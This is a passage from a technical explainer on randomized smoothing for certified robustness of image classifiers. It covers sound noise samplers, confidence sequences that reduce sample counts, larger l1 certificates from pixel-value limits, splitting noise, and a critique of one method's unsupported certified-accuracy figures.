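Two years earlier, in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Lin, Lou and colleagues proposed smoothing without floating-point arithmetic for phones and other small devices. On a desktop computer, their method took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 194.4 for ordinary smoothing. They considered rounding Gaussian noise but rejected it, partly because they thought the effect of the rounding would be hard to calculate precisely, a calculation Voráček and Hein later did with their table.

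Lin and colleagues instead used the discrete Gaussian distribution, in which the probability of a whole number a is proportional to e^(−(a−x)²/2σ²), the height of the bell curve at a. Voráček and Hein use the area under the curve around a. The two are often very close, but only the areas are the probabilities of rounded Gaussian noise. Using the heights requires a new theorem, whose proof Voráček and Hein could not verify.

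They object to a proof step that turns a probability p into a set of noisy images and assumes that the set has probability exactly p. With discrete noise, this is generally impossible. For σ = 1, for example, the noise is at most 0 with probability about 0.70 and at most 1 with probability about 0.94. For both p = 0.75 and p = 0.90, the proof's method gives the same set, "at most 1", whose probability is about 0.94.

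The formula also produces only whole-number radii when σ = 1, although changing two pixels by one level each gives a distance of √2. Voráček and Hein do not give an example of a false certificate from this method, but the objection to the proof is correct. Their own procedure avoids this problem by keeping the original theorem.

### Fewer samples

The sound procedure still runs the network 100,000 times per image, which now accounts for nearly all of the computation. In 2024, Voráček looked for ways to reduce this computation by changing the statistical procedure. The resulting methods use only the vote counts, so they work with either sampler.

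One improvement is the randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound mentioned earlier. The program calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, but multiplies the probability of the observed count itself by a random W between 0 and 1. If all n copies agree, the bound changes from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, W = 0.5 raises the radius only from about 1.91 to 1.92. If W is below 0.001, the bound reaches 1 and the radius is unlimited. That certificate will usually be false, but it appears no more often than the permitted error rate allows. The guarantee fails if someone keeps redrawing W until the radius looks good.

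Stopping early saves more computation when a program only needs to decide whether an image is robust at one particular radius. But if it checks an ordinary confidence bound after every vote, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can exceed α. Voráček therefore uses confidence sequences, whose bounds all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

One construction checks the votes only after 1, 2, 4, 8 copies and so on, and divides the permitted error among the checks in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The other uses an imaginary gambler who bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if the true probability were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, so if the gambler's stake grows that much, the program can reject that value of p.

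Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, for example, requires p to be above Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. With Voráček's betting rule, 25 unanimous votes are enough to establish this.

Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies. The table gives the average number of copies needed per CIFAR-10 image to decide whether it was robust at a given l2 radius.

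| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Repeated checks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting used between 40% and 73% fewer copies here, but only between 17% and 47% fewer when Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained network. The reduction is much larger compared with the usual 100,000 copies, although the program then returns only a yes or no for one radius. Early stopping would also make fresh noise practical, since at the speed Voráček and Hein measured, 531 fresh copies of a CIFAR-10 image would add only about 0.1 seconds.

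### Have others adopted these methods?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that neither the sound sampler nor the new bounds have become standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to programs that recognize altered copies of images, still uses Gaussian noise, a fixed number of samples and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces its own confidence intervals. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses confidence sequences based on betting, but takes them from other researchers.

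*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* cites Voráček and Hein's paper and explicitly makes no claim of soundness in floating-point arithmetic. It recalculates some of its certificates from the stored vote counts with guaranteed error bounds, and the number of certified images at each reported radius stays the same. However, this checks only the statistics, not the noise, which caused the false certificates described in the previous section.

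*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes even 2,000 runs per input as often too much computation, and reduces the number by weakening the guarantee instead of stopping early. It replaces the certificate with a test that needs one run, plus 50 to choose the label. The test may wrongly approve an input whose label an attacker has changed, but this happens for at most 5% of inputs on average. At an l2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

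## How do the limits on pixel values improve l1 certificates?

A sound sampler makes certificates true but not larger. Voráček and Hein's second paper, from 2023, enlarges certificates for the l1 distance, for which uniform noise works better than Gaussian noise.

### Uniform noise and the standard radius

Uniform noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of an image x are therefore spread evenly over a cube centred at x, with sides of length 2λ and one dimension for each pixel value. As before, a program runs F on many copies and calculates a lower bound on p, the probability of the most common label A.

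Suppose an attacker changes the pixel values by δ₁, δ₂ and so on. The cube moves with the image, and the old and new cubes overlap in a box with sides of length 2λ − |δᵢ|. As a share of the whole cube, the overlap is

S = (1 − |δ₁|/2λ) × (1 − |δ₂|/2λ) × …

F receives the same pictures with the same probabilities inside the overlap, so its votes there do not change. In the worst case, F gives label A to every picture in the part the cube left and another label to every picture in the part it newly covers. The probability of A then falls from p to p − (1 − S).

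Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for l1 Certified Robustness*, write out a proof that the lost share, 1 − S, is at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, where ‖δ‖₁ is the l1 size of the change. The smoothed answer therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

R = 2λ(p − 1/2).

For λ = 2 and p = 0.99, the radius is 4 × 0.49 = 1.96.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that this radius is tight, meaning that no larger one holds for every F with the same p. For example, suppose F depends on a single pixel value, which is 0, and returns A whenever the noisy value is below 1.96. With λ = 2, the noisy value is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, so p is 3.96/4 = 0.99. If the attacker raises the pixel value to 1.96, the noisy value ranges from −0.04 to 3.96, and the probability of A is exactly 1/2.

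Other researchers had published this certificate a year earlier without experiments. When Yang and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, they certified 49% of the images at an l1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4. The best earlier method, which used Laplace noise, reached 40% and 14%. Stability training, which rewards a network for giving similar outputs with and without noise, raised the results for uniform noise to 55% and 39%. A radius of 4 is enough to turn four pixel values from black to white, or to change 1,020 values by one level each.

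### A worst case that no valid image can reach

The attack that limits the standard radius for the one-pixel classifier needs a pixel value of 1.96, but a valid pixel value cannot exceed 1. If the attacker raises the value only to 1, the noisy values range from −1 to 3, and A still has a probability of 2.96/4 = 0.74.

Voráček and Hein used the limits on pixel values to derive new formulas for the certified radius. They report significant improvements in certified l1 robustness with the same classifiers and noise as before. In his thesis abstract, Voráček describes the result more modestly, as an improvement "in a certain setting".

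The overlap S is enough to reconstruct how such a gain can arise, although their own formulae may go further. Between two valid images, no pixel value can differ by more than 1. For a given l1 size, S is smallest when the attacker concentrates the change in as few values as possible. Two changes a and b, measured as fractions of 2λ, leave an overlap of

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab,

and if a + b is fixed, ab is smallest when a and b are as unequal as possible. Without limits on the pixel values, the attacker would put everything into one value. With them, the worst possible attack changes as many values as it can by 1 and puts the remainder into one more.

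In the example with 2λ = 4 and p = 0.99, label A keeps its majority as long as S is greater than 0.51. Changing two values by 1 leaves (3/4)² = 0.5625, which is enough, while changing three leaves only about 0.42. The limit is therefore at 2 + t, where

(3/4)² × (1 − t/4) = 0.51.

This gives t ≈ 0.37, so the certified radius rises from 1.96 to about 2.37.

The standard formula overestimates the loss here because it counts some lost pictures twice. It adds 1/4 for each of the two full changes, for a total of 1/2. But 1/16 of the noisy pictures lie outside the new cube in both directions, so the true loss is 7/16.

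### How large can the gain be?

The same calculation gives these radii for two amounts of noise:

| 2λ | p | Standard radius | Radius for valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 2.37 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 3.60 | 4.10 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 5.88 | 7.75 |

The limits on pixel values don't improve certificates for radii up to 1, because an attacker can still put the whole change into one pixel value. Above 1, the gain from this argument grows with the noise and with p. It never exceeds 39%, because an attacker can always spread a change thinly over many values, which leaves an overlap of only about e^(−‖δ‖₁/2λ).

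With 2λ = 12, certifying a radius of 4 requires a p above 0.833 under the standard formula and above 0.794 under the new one. Only images with p between these values gain a certificate at that radius, so the increase in certified accuracy depends on how many such images there are. The new formula adds almost no computation, since it uses the same vote counts and needs only a few more multiplications. Someone who has stored the counts from an old experiment can recalculate its radii without running the network again.

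A formula could also use the values of the particular image. A medium-grey pixel value of 0.5 can change by at most 0.5 in either direction, so an image made up entirely of such values would get a radius of 2.52 in the example instead of 2.37. But the worst attack in the example changes only three values, so an image with three values at 0 or 1 gains nothing from this refinement. Many photographs have at least three such values.

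The limits on pixel values do not help in this way for Gaussian noise and l2 distance. The overlap of the two Gaussian distributions depends only on the l2 length of the change, so ruling out a large change to one pixel leaves many other changes that are just as harmful.

The limits do help when converting an l2 certificate into an l1 certificate. If no pixel value changes by more than 1, squaring a change never makes it larger, so the squared l2 distance is at most the l1 distance. An l2 radius R greater than 1 therefore guarantees an l1 radius of R² for valid images, instead of R. In the CIFAR-10 tests of the previous section, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 certified about 18% of images at l2 radius 1.5, which converts to l1 radius 2.25. Yang and colleagues certified far more images with uniform noise, 43% at l1 radius 2.5, though they used a different network.

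### Does the gain come from a weaker attacker?

The two kinds of certificate cover different inputs. In the example, the standard certificate covers an input in which one pixel value changes from 0 to 1.5, but the larger certificate does not. So one could object that the radius grew only because fewer inputs count as attacks.

Voráček and Hein answer that anyone can "trivially detect" an input outside the image space. A program only has to check whether every value lies between 0 and 1, and an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store values outside that range.

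Instead of rejecting invalid inputs, a system can clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 before it adds noise. Since the original image is valid, clipping never moves a value further from the original, so the clipped input is a valid image within the same l1 distance. The smoothed classifier therefore gives it the certified answer. With clipping, the larger certificate covers every input within its radius, including the invalid ones.

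Researchers who design attacks had already adopted the same restriction. In *Mind the Box* (2021), Croce and Hein argued that an l1 attack on images should search only the valid images within the radius. Popular attacks were weaker because they handled the pixel limits only approximately. An attack that handled the limits correctly showed that earlier work had overestimated the l1 robustness of its classifiers. The restriction was therefore in use two years before Voráček and Hein applied it to certificates, and was not invented to make certificates look better.

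The objection does apply to data without natural limits, such as some sensor measurements. If values can range from 0 to 10, the gain begins only at radii above 10.

### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi had already improved on uniform noise by splitting the range of pixel values at random instead of adding noise. For each pixel value, their method draws a random split point s between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 1/2. If s is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and F receives the midpoint of the part that contains the pixel value. If s is 1 or more, F receives 1/2, which reveals nothing about the pixel. Changing a pixel value by δᵢ changes what F receives only if s lies between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. The probability that F receives a different picture is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2λ, which is the same bound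 as for uniform noise.

The sum of the probabilities is a valid bound even if the split points are not independent. Levine and Feizi therefore draw only one random number and obtain each split point by adding a fixed offset to it, starting again from 0 when the result passes 2λ. On images with 256 levels, this random number needs only 2λ × 255 possible values, or 1,020 for λ = 2. A program can try all of them and calculate the votes exactly, so the certificate has no failure probability. With independent split points, it would have to try every combination of 1,020 possibilities per pixel value, which is infeasible.

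Uniform noise does not allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels that receive the same noise. F outputs yes if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and no otherwise. The noise cancels out in the difference, so the smoothed classifier always outputs yes for the values 0.8 and 0.2, and always no for 0.6 and 0.4. A valid certificate with λ = 0.5 would guarantee the same output at every l1 distance below 0.5, but these two inputs are only 0.4 apart.

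Exact votes also allow a label with p below 1/2 to be certified, because the other votes no longer have to be treated as if they all went to a single rival. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Threat Models* (2022) calculates the radius by dividing the difference between the top two scores by the rate at which scores can change, here 1/(2λ), and halving the result. With λ = 2, scores of 0.45 and 0.25 give a radius of 0.4.

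The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at several l1 radii. The figures for Laplace noise come from Yang and colleagues, and the others come from Levine and Feizi, who reran the experiments with uniform noise. The last two rows use the best noise level and the better of two training methods at each radius.

| Noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
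| Uniform | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Splitting, deterministic | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

At the highest noise level they tested, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds with splitting noise, compared with 13.44 seconds with uniform noise and 100,000 samples. At medium noise levels, most of the improvement in accuracy came from computing the votes exactly. At high levels, it came mainly from the noisy inputs to the network. With uniform noise and λ = 2, three quarters of the noisy values lie between −1 and 2, where they carry no information about the original pixel. The network has to learn to ignore that whole range, whereas with splitting noise it only has to ignore the value 1/2.

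Splitting noise also avoids the leak through rounding. The midpoint depends only on the split point and on which side of it the pixel lies, so F receives exactly the same number from two images whose pixels lie on the same side. On 8-bit images, the split points lie halfway between pixel levels, so rounding cannot move a pixel to the other side. The certificate then requires only that the network always gives the same output for the same input.

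The deterministic version cannot use the product S, however, because multiplying the probabilities requires independent split points. Suppose 2λ = 4, two pixel values change from 0 to 1, and their offsets are 0 and 2. The first change affects F when the shared random number is between 0 and 1, and the second when it is between 2 and 3. These ranges do not overlap, so the total probability is 1/2, instead of the 7/16 that independent split points would give. An attacker who knows the offsets can look for such pairs among the thousands of values in an image.

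Independent split points would make the product valid again, but the program would again need random samples and have a small failure probability. This argument, at least, cannot give both the larger radius for valid images and the exact calculation. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which builds new certificates from existing ones, lists both results as candidates for future work.

### A faster method with much larger numbers

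*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports l1 results far above all of these. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, it gives a certified accuracy of 81.0% at radius 3 for a network trained without noise. It compares its results with two Laplace-noise methods and the uniform noise of Yang and colleagues, but omits splitting noise and the box-constraint result. More seriously, the smoothing theorem does not support its certificates.

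The method runs the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy copies. It approximates all but the last layer by a linear function near that image and uses this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the network's output scores, which it treats as Gaussian. It then replaces the resulting distribution of label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is simpler. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often A has the highest probability, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on that frequency, and uses the bound in the usual formula for the radius.

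This bound is valid for the Dirichlet distribution, but the theorem requires a bound on how often F itself returns A on noisy copies. The paper proves that the last replacement is accurate, up to a constant it does not calculate, when the output scores vary little. It does not bound the error of the linear approximation, and the certified radius does not account for either error. The derivation also covers only Gaussian noise, so the l1 results with uniform noise have even less theoretical support.

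The paper's l2 results suggest that the errors are large. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p of at least 0.84. The new method certifies 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, while ordinary smoothing, also with a network trained without noise, certifies 0.8%. With 100,000 real noisy copies, the bound on p in ordinary smoothing is less than half a percentage point below the true value. So for most of the images that the new method certifies, its supposed lower bound on p must be higher than the true p.

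The overlap argument does not apply if the approximation itself is used as the classifier. The theorem relies on a single fixed F that receives noisy copies of both images, but this method builds a new approximation around each input. Some of the resulting certificates may still be true, but the 81.0% is an estimate of robustness and does not belong in the same table as the certified accuracies above.
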